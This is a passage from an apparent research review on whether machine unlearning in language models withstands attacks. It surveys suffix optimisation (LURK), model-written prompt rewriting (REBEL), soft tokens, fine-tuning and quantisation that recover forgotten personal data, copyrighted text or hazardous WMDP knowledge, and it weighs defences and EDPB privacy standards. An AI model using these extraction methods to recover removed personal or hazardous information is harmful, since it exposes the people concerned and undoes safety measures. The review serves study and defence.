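To and Le (2025), in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, automated the search for wording. Their system, LURK, adds a suffix of real tokens to a prompt and improves it by greedy coordinate gradient for up to 200 rounds. After each round a commercial language model checks whether the reply contains a name from the books that was not in the prompt, and the search stops at the first success. They applied it to 250 unfinished sentences about Harry's world:

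| Model | Original, no attack | Eldan and Russinovich's method, before and after LURK | Task vector, before and after LURK |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0% | 0% → 5.2% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 32.7% | 0% → 8.4% | 0.04% → 4.0% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 69.7% | 15.5% → 53.4% | 29.1% → 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 54.6% | 22.7% → 67.3% | 45.8% → 84.9% |

These rises look large, but a suffix could have scored a success just by forcing the model to produce its target text. In To and Le's example, that text was "Let's meet a famous wizard! Harry Potter is", and one of the checker's instructions lists "Harry Potter" among the names that count as leaks. The reply also didn't have to complete the sentence correctly. In one printed success, the model used a real name from the books but wrongly said that all four balls in Quidditch are called Quaffles.

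To and Le used a model that had never trained on the Harry Potter books to measure the quality of unlearning. It would also have been a suitable control for the attack, but they did not attack it. They compared attacked unlearned models with original models that they had not attacked, which probably explains how a model could appear to know more after unlearning than before. The replies with specific names are still suggestive, but the percentages do not measure retained knowledge.

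### Prompts written by a model that knows the answer

Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *REBEL*, let a second language model rewrite each question. It produces 1,500 versions, a judge scores the replies by how much they reveal, and the rewriting continues from the best ones for up to five rounds and 4,220 prompts. On TOFU's largest forget set they compared the result with the plain question and with 1,000 sampled replies without any refinement of the prompt:

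| Unlearning method | Plain question | 1,000 samples | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.0% | 45.3% | 60.0% |
| NPO | 4.8% | 18.8% | 36.3% |
| Alternate preference optimisation | 1.5% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| "I don't know", two versions | 0% and 0.5% | 4.8% and 3.3% | 22.0% each |
| RMU | 0.3% | 1.8% | 16.5% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 1.8% | 8.3% |

SimNPO is a version of NPO that needs no comparison with the original model. Alternate preference optimisation trains the model to prefer a plausible substitute to the true answer.

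The model that writes the prompts receives the true answer with instructions not to reveal it, but its prompts sometimes do. For a question about where an invented author grew up, one printed prompt contained the answer in an instruction to reflect on a "childhood in Karachi", although the model under attack had already named Karachi in reply to the plain question. Other prompts only hint at the answer. One model declined to name an author's genre but answered "Star Wars" to a prompt about which universe his writing enchants, and the word "universe" rules out most genres. Choosing the best of 4,220 prompts can add another 12 bits of information about the answer.

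On 100 biology questions from WMDP, REBEL raised one "I don't know" model's score from 32% to 93%, well above any of the original Llama 3's scores on the full set. For these questions, the instructions also tell the prompt writer to argue against the strongest wrong option and add key words unique to the right one. This effectively supplies the answer, so the 93% is almost no evidence of what the model retained.

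*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) dropped a similar method from its tests because the method's prompts kept giving away clues. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* reported success rates above 70% with prompts in REBEL's style, but its automatic judge counted a reply as a leak at a score of only 0.2 out of 1, and a human reader agreed with the judge on seven of ten replies. Its leading example is the recovered birthplace of an author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, whose surname hints at the answer, Kuwait City.

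The same study found that translating the questions into seven languages recovered almost nothing, with 2.95% of replies passing its test. All four unlearned models leaked exactly 10% in German and nothing in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. These uniform results suggest that the leaks depended on which questions were easy to guess and hardly at all on the unlearning method. The test counted words shared with a reference answer, so it might miss a right answer in another script.

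### Changing the weights without adding facts

Fine-tuning on unrelated text is a cleaner test in one respect, because the new data cannot contain the answers. The clearest case is still Che and colleagues' single update on harmless biology papers, which restored hundreds of answers at once. Zhang and colleagues credit several earlier studies, including *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), with recovering unlearned content by fine-tuning on the forgotten data, loosely related data or unrelated data. The first two kinds are open to the objection that the auditor taught the model the answers again. Rybak and colleagues fine-tuned two WMDP models, one unlearned with NPO and the other with SimNPO, on a little of the forgotten data. Both relearned it at a similar pace, although REBEL had succeeded on 60% of questions with one and 33% with the other.

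Hu and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhiwei Zhang and others (a different group from the key-word study) that partly restored unlearned knowledge by lowering the numerical precision of the weights. This adds no information, but it can cancel changes made by unlearning. For example, if unlearning changed a weight from 0.312 to 0.318, rounding to the nearest 0.05 turns both into 0.30.

Rounding the model's weights barely helped Hu and colleagues recover their own records. They rounded from 16 bits to 8 and to 4, and tested birth years and insurance numbers. With ordinary decoding, the largest improvement was on insurance numbers after unlearning with NPO, where the error fell from 87% to 78%, though random guessing also gives an error below 90%. Coarse rounding could also destroy information that was recoverable from the ranking of digits by likelihood. After gradient ascent with the penalty,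 choosing the least likely digits gave the insurance numbers with an error of 11% at full precision but 80% at 4 bits. A number that appears in only one record may depend on finer differences between weights than a fact that appears in many training texts, but these tests can't confirm that.

### A stress test in which most prompts failed

Diamant and colleagues provide the main evidence on the other side. They tested five methods on WMDP with two models, and in one experiment they placed worked questions and answers before each test question. Examples from the same field might bring back knowledge that was only slightly out of reach. The table shows scores on the biology questions with harmless examples from school and college biology, and with optimised real text. The last column shows scores on 100 harmless questions about neighbouring topics.

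| Model and method | Plain question | With harmless examples | With optimised text | Harmless neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 69.1% | 67.6% | – | 100% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 24.7% | 28.1% | 26% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 33.2% | 39.1% | 49.1% | 48% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 26.5% | 54.2% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 24.7% | 60.1% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 24.8% | 62.5% | 38% |
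| Zephyr, original | 65.9% | 63.6% | – | 98% |
| RMU | 31.7% | 28.6% | 36.4% | 47% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 26.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% | 28% |
| NPO | 25.3% | 24.7% | 51.7% | 26% |
| SimNPO | 45.6% | 26.7% | 41.4% | 67% |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 28.8% | 47.4% | 36% |

Examples failed to recover the knowledge for every unlearning method except Erasure of Language Memory, which trains a model to answer like a novice in the subject. Models unlearned with the other methods scored near 25% even when the examples were worked questions from the hazardous set. Two other attacks, one that holds a conversation with the model and one that inserts invented dialogue, also failed in most cases.

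The worked examples seem to have disrupted the models' ability to answer, which leaves open whether they still had the knowledge. When Diamant and colleagues put worked examples about neighbouring topics in front of harmless questions on those topics, all eight models treated with the other four methods scored exactly 25 out of 100. Each model would get that score if it chose the same letter every time and the answer key were evenly balanced. The Zephyr model treated with SimNPO had answered 67 of those questions correctly without the examples, so it clearly had that knowledge and stopped showing it.

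The optimised text did much better, but long optimised prefixes can in principle store answers to multiple-choice questions, so the text itself may have supplied some of them. The harmless examples raised Zephyr's score from 26.6% to 55.8% without containing any hazardous facts. They also slightly lowered the original model's score, so they did not simply make the test easier.

### Which methods left the knowledge in place

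The evidence is clearest against training to answer "I don't know", because the restricted ranking recovered records that the unlearning had left untouched. It is next clearest against Erasure of Language Memory, at least in its Zephyr version. Gradient ascent and its variants leave the records readable in the weights, whichever stage of training put them there. The recovered news answers suggest that task vectors also leave knowledge in the model, though the reservation about repeated attempts applies.

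NPO withstood attacks when the model had to forget random postcodes, but not when it had to forget news or biology. A random postcode has no connection to anything else the model knows, whereas a fact about a virus or a public figure has many. Lowering the probability of one set of answers may leave the model able to reach the fact through those connections. SimNPO and OrthoGrad failed against optimised text on Llama 3, but the text may have supplied part of the answers. Ruling that out would require repeating the attack on a model without the knowledge.

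RMU is the hardest method to judge because, so far, its resistance seems to come with damage to the rest of the model. Diamant and colleagues recovered almost no unlearned knowledge from their Llama 3 version, but it had also lost nearly all the neighbouring knowledge, and its score on a broad test of general knowledge had dropped from 60% to 40%. Che and colleagues' version kept more of its general ability, but tampering restored much of its score on the unlearned material.

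Newer unlearning methods may leak less. *Leak@k*, which found leaks in existing methods by sampling many replies per question, proposes a method called RULE and reports that it shows no leakage on TOFU. But sampling is a weak test of that claim, because it finds answers that unlearning has pushed slightly down the ranking and would almost never have drawn the postcodes that Hu and colleagues read from the very bottom.

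## What unlearning should be expected to withstand

Whether a successful soft-token attack counts as a failure of unlearning depends on what unlearning is supposed to achieve. One standard requires the unlearned model to behave like a model retrained without the forget set. A stricter one requires that no input an attacker can give makes the model produce the removed content.

### Matching a retrained model

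Under the first standard, an attack matters only if it gets more out of the unlearned model than out of the retrained one. Let $s$ be a removed fact, and let an auditor run the same attack on both models, optimising it separately on each. The requirement is then

$$P(\text{attack on } f_u \text{ yields } s) \le P(\text{attack on } f_{ret} \text{ yields } s) + \varepsilon$$

with $\varepsilon$ a small tolerance.

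With a full-answer target, both probabilities are close to 1. Chen and colleagues got every TOFU answer from a model that had never seen the invented authors. They didn't attack a retrained model, but training on 180 other invented authors would hardly make a model more difficult to force. The inequality therefore holds, and the attack's success does not count as a failure of unlearning. With an affirmative target, the retrained model can only guess. If the unlearned model gives an invented author's birthplace far more often than the retrained one does, unlearning has failed by this standard.

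The auditor has to compare success rates on the unlearned and retrained models, not their replies to a single input. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that crafted inputs can make the two behave differently even when the models are statistically indistinguishable, and it treats this as a privacy risk. But two models retrained with different random seeds would probably differ on some crafted inputs too, so such a difference doesn't necessarily come from the forget set.

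### When the order of training matters

Some methods may be unable to meet the first standard. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied methods that use only gradients computed on the forget set, such as gradient ascent and NPO. Developers train language models in stages, and two models that go through the same stages in different orders end up with different weights. Yu and colleagues proved that, in linear regression, gradient ascent makes this difference grow exponentially.

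A model with a single weight $\theta$, whose forget set contributes the loss $\theta^2$, shows why. Gradient ascent with a step size of 0.05 multiplies $\theta$ by 1.1 at every step. Two models that start 0.1 apart, at 1.0 and 1.1, are 11.7 apart after 50 steps. At least one of them must then be more than 5.8 away from the retrained model's weight, whatever that weight is. Giving each model its own retrained counterpart, trained in the matching order, only delays the problem, because the counterparts stay a fixed distance apart while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing.

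After five steps, though, the gap in this example is only 0.16, and developers do stop early. Yu and colleagues therefore tested language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each one on general instructions, TOFU, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests, and changed only the position of the refusals in that sequence. They then made the models unlearn the refusals. For the 8-billion-weight Llama model, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by these amounts:

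| Position of the refusals in training | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Last | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Unlearning was nearly always slowest when it came right after the model learned the material. The order of training also affected whether unlearning one phrasing of a reply extended to another. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model two phrasings of the same unsafe reply and made it unlearn one. In four of six training orders, only that phrasing became less likely, while in the other two, both did.

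These experiments show that the same procedure can have very different effects on models with the same training data. They don't measure how far any of the models was from a retrained one, so for language models the impossibility is inferred from these differences. Yu and colleagues also exclude methods that use the retain set, methods that prepare for unlearning during training, and methods with a formal guarantee. They doubt that methods using the retain set can scale to large models, because more varied data tends to require more retained data.

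The retrained model remains useful for comparison even if no low-compute method is certain to reproduce it. An unlearned model that has become worse at arithmetic is no longer equivalent to a retrained one, but it may reveal no more of the forget set than the retrained one does, which is all the inequality above requires.

### Withholding the content from every input

A model that can copy text can't meet the second standard, taken literally, even without soft tokens. Anyone can type "Repeat the following: N5J2E7", and the model will produce the postcode. A soft token optimised towards the full answer does the same thing in a form that people can't read.

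A model could pass the strict standard only if it never wrote that one postcode, even when a user supplied it. It would then have to distinguish the postcode from 17.6 million others, so its weights would contain the information that unlearning was supposed to remove. Gradient ascent already has this effect when it pushes the right characters to the bottom of the ranking. The strict standard therefore conflicts with the first one, since nothing in a retrained model's training would make it treat one person's postcode differently from any other.

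The failure matters little to the person whose postcode it is, because an attacker who must supply the postcode to the optimisation already knows it. The greater danger is that someone misreads the result or presents it as proof of a leak.

A more reasonable standard excludes inputs made with knowledge of the answer. Hu and colleagues followed this rule by keeping the answers from their auditor. They describe a model by two numbers: $\alpha$, the lowest error of its ordinary replies on the forget set, and $\beta$, the error that remains after an audit. The gap $\alpha - \beta$ measures how much the audit recovered.

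An affirmative target satisfies this restriction, and so does a universal attack tested on questions about other people. Unlearning should withstand both.

### An attacker who knows part of the text

The case is harder when an attacker knows only part of the answer. Chen and colleagues suspect that part of a text might be enough as a target, but they didn't test this.

Their own experiments give it little support. They showed that soft tokens can make a model produce text that the attacker specifies, but an attacker who knows only the first half of a text can't specify the rest. Suppose someone knows the first five digits of a nine-digit number, optimises soft tokens to produce those five, and lets the model continue. The optimisation has no information about the last four digits, so a model without the number would complete it correctly about once in 10,000 attempts, and the chance of a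 correct completion in 100 attempts is at most about 1%. If the unlearned model completes the number much more often, the digits came from its weights, and the unlearning failed to remove them.

The known part may also make the rest easy to guess, as when a biography mentions a childhood in Kuwait City and the missing fact is the country of birth. A model retrained without that fact would also output it, so running the same attack on the retrained model helps distinguish a guess from a fact that unlearning failed to remove.

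Fine-tuning experiments give better evidence about attackers who know only part of what a model was made to unlearn. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model unlearn a whole forget set, fine-tuned it again on 80% of that set, and tested it on the other 20%. They followed earlier work in splitting the set so that the two parts were as unrelated as possible. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the score of a model treated with RMU rose from 28.7% to 54.6% on the part withheld from the attacker, close to the original model's 57.6%. Optimising one shared soft prompt on the same 80% would show whether an attacker could recover the withheld knowledge without changing the weights.

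### What European privacy law looks at

The retrained model fits best as a standard when the goal is to remove personal data. Hu and colleagues point out that one person's insurance number can't be worked out from another's, or from a date of birth. A model trained without the record therefore has nothing to infer the number from, unless the number also appears elsewhere in the data.

The law applies a somewhat different test, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body that brings together the EU's data protection authorities, set out in December 2024. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that someone extracts a person's data directly from the model, and that the data comes out in reply to queries, intentionally or not. Authorities have to consider "all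 the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anybody else. They look at the cost, the time, the available technology, how the developer released the model, and what additional information an attacker may have.

An attack that targets the full answer seems to fall outside this test, because the attacker must already have the personal data and so extracts nothing. When the weights are public, an attack that targets an affirmative reply falls inside it, since it needs only a question and a short computation. Reading the ranking of allowed characters also falls inside the test. After one kind of unlearning, this method recovered most of Hu and colleagues' invented postcodes in full.

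Both likelihoods must be insignificant for *any* person whose data went into training, so an average score is a poor measure of compliance. If an attack recovers one person's number and nothing about 399 others, the average will look excellent, but the model may still fail. The EDPB also notes that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks, so withstanding rewording does not show that a model can withstand soft tokens.

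### How access changes the test

The EDPB allows authorities to expect different levels of testing for a model that only a company's employees can use and for a public model, which unknown people may attack with unknown methods. Customers of a text-only service can't submit soft tokens, so the relevant attacks for them use ordinary text.

Even if the weights are kept private, authorities should consider direct access to the model and its unintended disclosure, including theft of the weights. Some safeguards work only while the weights stay private. Hu and colleagues observe that methods that alter the prompt or the choice of output leave the original information in the weights, where anyone who downloads the model can reach it.

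Attackers can also develop an attack using a different model from their target. In *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, text suffixes optimised on the original model worked almost as well against the unlearned model as suffixes optimised on the unlearned model itself. If a developer publishes a model and later offers an unlearned version as a service, attackers can therefore use the published model to develop suffixes against the service.

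In July 2026 the EDPB adopted draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for public consultation. According to Mondaq's summary, *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* (2026), data is anonymous only if the likelihood of identifying someone is "insignificant in reality", and this can differ from one organisation to another. On that reasoning, the same model might be anonymous for a customer with a text interface but not for the company that holds its weights.

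### Copyright and hazardous knowledge

For copyrighted text, Hu and colleagues describe the aim as preventing word-for-word reproduction. Kuratov and colleagues reproduced 1,568 tokens of a book with a soft token, a vector that takes up 8,192 bytes. At roughly four characters per token, the passage would take up about 6,300 bytes as plain text. Anyone who uses such a vector supplies more data than the passage itself takes up, so the result is poor evidence that the model contains a copy. A long passage that follows from a short prompt is much better evidence, though the law may not draw the same distinction.

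For hazardous knowledge, matching a model retrained without it may be too weak a standard. Facts about cyberattacks overlap with ordinary computer security, and harmless facts can be combined into harmful knowledge, so a capable model might work out some of what its developer left out of training. A developer who wants to prevent misuse cares how much help the model can give, whether it remembers the material or infers it.

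An attacker who doesn't know a dangerous procedure can't use it as a full-answer target, but can fine-tune the model if its weights are public. Shankar and colleagues cite tests in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had removed. Unlearning gives a published model little protection if it withstands soft-token attacks but not fine-tuning.

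### Training against perturbed activations

One way to make unlearning more robust is to attack the model while it unlearns. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, introduced latent adversarial unlearning, which alternates between two steps. First, with the weights frozen, it optimises a vector $\delta$ that brings the forgotten answer $y$ back when added to the activations at one layer. Then it changes the weights to make the answer unlikely even with that vector in place. For gradient ascent, this amounts to

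$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \kappa} \; \log P_\theta(y \mid x, \delta)$$

where $\kappa$ limits the size of the vector. The researchers used the fourth layer and six optimisation steps.

On RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, Llama 3 was scored by word overlap with the correct answers. Its score on the material to be forgotten was 76.9 before unlearning, 40.3 after NPO, and 15.5 after NPO with the added vectors. Its score on related knowledge that it should have kept also fell, from 87.6 to 75.1 with NPO and to 63.3 with the added vectors. Optimised text suffixes raised the scores of the ordinary NPO models by nearly twice as much as those of the models trained with the added vectors.

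That robustness test used real text, not soft tokens, and one result gives reason to doubt that the robustness extends to soft tokens. When the researchers placed the vector at the embedding layer, where soft tokens enter the model, the training had no benefit. They think this is because a vector there changes the whole prompt, whereas an attacker adds something after the prompt. Training against appended soft tokens would be the obvious alternative. An unoptimised random vector also made unlearning more effective, so some of the gain may come from noise rather than from training against attacks.

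Related methods alter the activations in different ways. *Unlearning Imperative* (2025), a survey, describes Random Mapping Adversarial Training, which maps sensitive material to noise and, during training, simulates attempts to recover it. Such protection may be limited, since Che and colleagues found that tampering with a model still restored most of its score after RMU with latent adversarial training.

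### Changing what fine-tuning can't easily restore

Xiao and colleagues looked for the reason that fine-tuning undoes unlearning so quickly. When a model reads the forget set, its activations vary mostly along a few directions, the dominant components. Unlearning mainly changes the activations along these directions, and fine-tuning can easily change them back. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change that an attacker reverses along direction $k$ after $T$ steps is about

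$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ a constant. If an attack reverses 95% of the change along a dominant direction, it reverses only 3% along one with a hundredth of the variance.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the average activation and the dominant components from the activations before it calculates the unlearning loss, so the loss acts mostly on the remaining directions. MCU worked best combined with two existing techniques. MLP Breaking makes the output of certain blocks in each layer as unlike the original as possible, and Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) filters dominant components out of the weight updates. The table gives accuracy on the withheld 20% of the forget set, before and after fine-tuning on the other 80%, along with results on a test of general knowledge.

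| Forget set | Method | Before attack | After attack | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | None | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| | RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| | MLP Breaking and CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| | The same with MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |
| Biology | None | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| | RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| | MLP Breaking and CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| | The same with MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

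Much of the improvement over RMU came from the two older techniques. Adding only MCU to RMU lowered the post-attack score on the cybersecurity questions by less than one point. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the scores before and after the attack, which MCU cut from 17 points to 5.7 on those questions. Half of that reduction came from a higher score before the attack, so the post-attack score is the better guide.

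The MCU paper leaves attacks on the model's input, which would include soft tokens, to future work. A soft prompt shared across many questions has to push them in a similar direction, so it might also depend on the dominant components. If so, MCU would offer some protection against universal attacks, but an attack on an individual question that targets the full answer wouldn't need the old knowledge.

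Another method, *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is less relevant to soft-token attacks. It locates the layers that contribute most to recalling the unwanted facts and pushes the activations for those facts away from their original values. It also removes from each update the parts that would disturb other knowledge. The model lost 1.7% of its general performance on WMDP and 3.1% on MUSE, a benchmark of news and books, but these figures measure side effects rather than resistance to attack.

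*BLADE* (2026) tests its method on TOFU against reworded questions, jailbreak prompts, attempts to detect training data, and optimised text suffixes, but not against soft tokens. On the smallest forget set, suffixes succeeded less often against BLADE than against any competing method, and on larger sets it was about level with the best competitor. Its resistance weakened when an attacker fine-tuned the model on the forget set.

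### Leaving the data out

The simplest way to match a model that never learned something is to leave it out of the training data. In its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the EDPB recommends that developers exclude certain websites, filter out categories of personal data, and use synthetic data where they can. If the filter catches everything it is meant to remove, the resulting model has never been trained on that data.

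Chen and colleagues in effect tested soft tokens against filtering when they attacked models that had never been trained on the material, which were as easy to force as the fine-tuned ones. Even perfect filtering would therefore not protect a model from full-answer targets, which is another reason not to demand such protection from unlearning. Filtering does prevent an affirmative target from bringing out the removed material, because the model never learned it. In practice, filters miss some material, and a developer can't use them to answer a deletion request that arrives after training.

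*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) proposes preparing for such requests by building the model so that knowledge from a particular source, such as the Harry Potter books, depends on a component called a sink, which the developer can later switch off. Real-token prompts optimised to bring out text from the books did no better against the model with its sink off than against a retrained model. By comparison, ten steps of fine-tuning were enough to reverse NPO. The test with real-token prompts doesn't show what soft tokens would do. A developer who publishes the weights would also have to delete the sink, since anyone could otherwise switch it back on.

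If a model has already been made to unlearn, its developer can use distillation, which means training a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one on text unrelated to the forget set. The fresh model copies the unlearned model's behaviour, so it should not acquire knowledge that never affects that behaviour. Chen and colleagues' knowledge-distillation version was made by editing an existing model, so it doesn't test this idea.

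The choice of training text would matter a great deal. If the fresh model learned to match the full probabilities of a model treated with gradient ascent, and the text included questions about the people in the forget set, it could also learn to rank their postcodes last. An auditor could then read the postcodes from the new model, as Hu and colleagues did from the old one.
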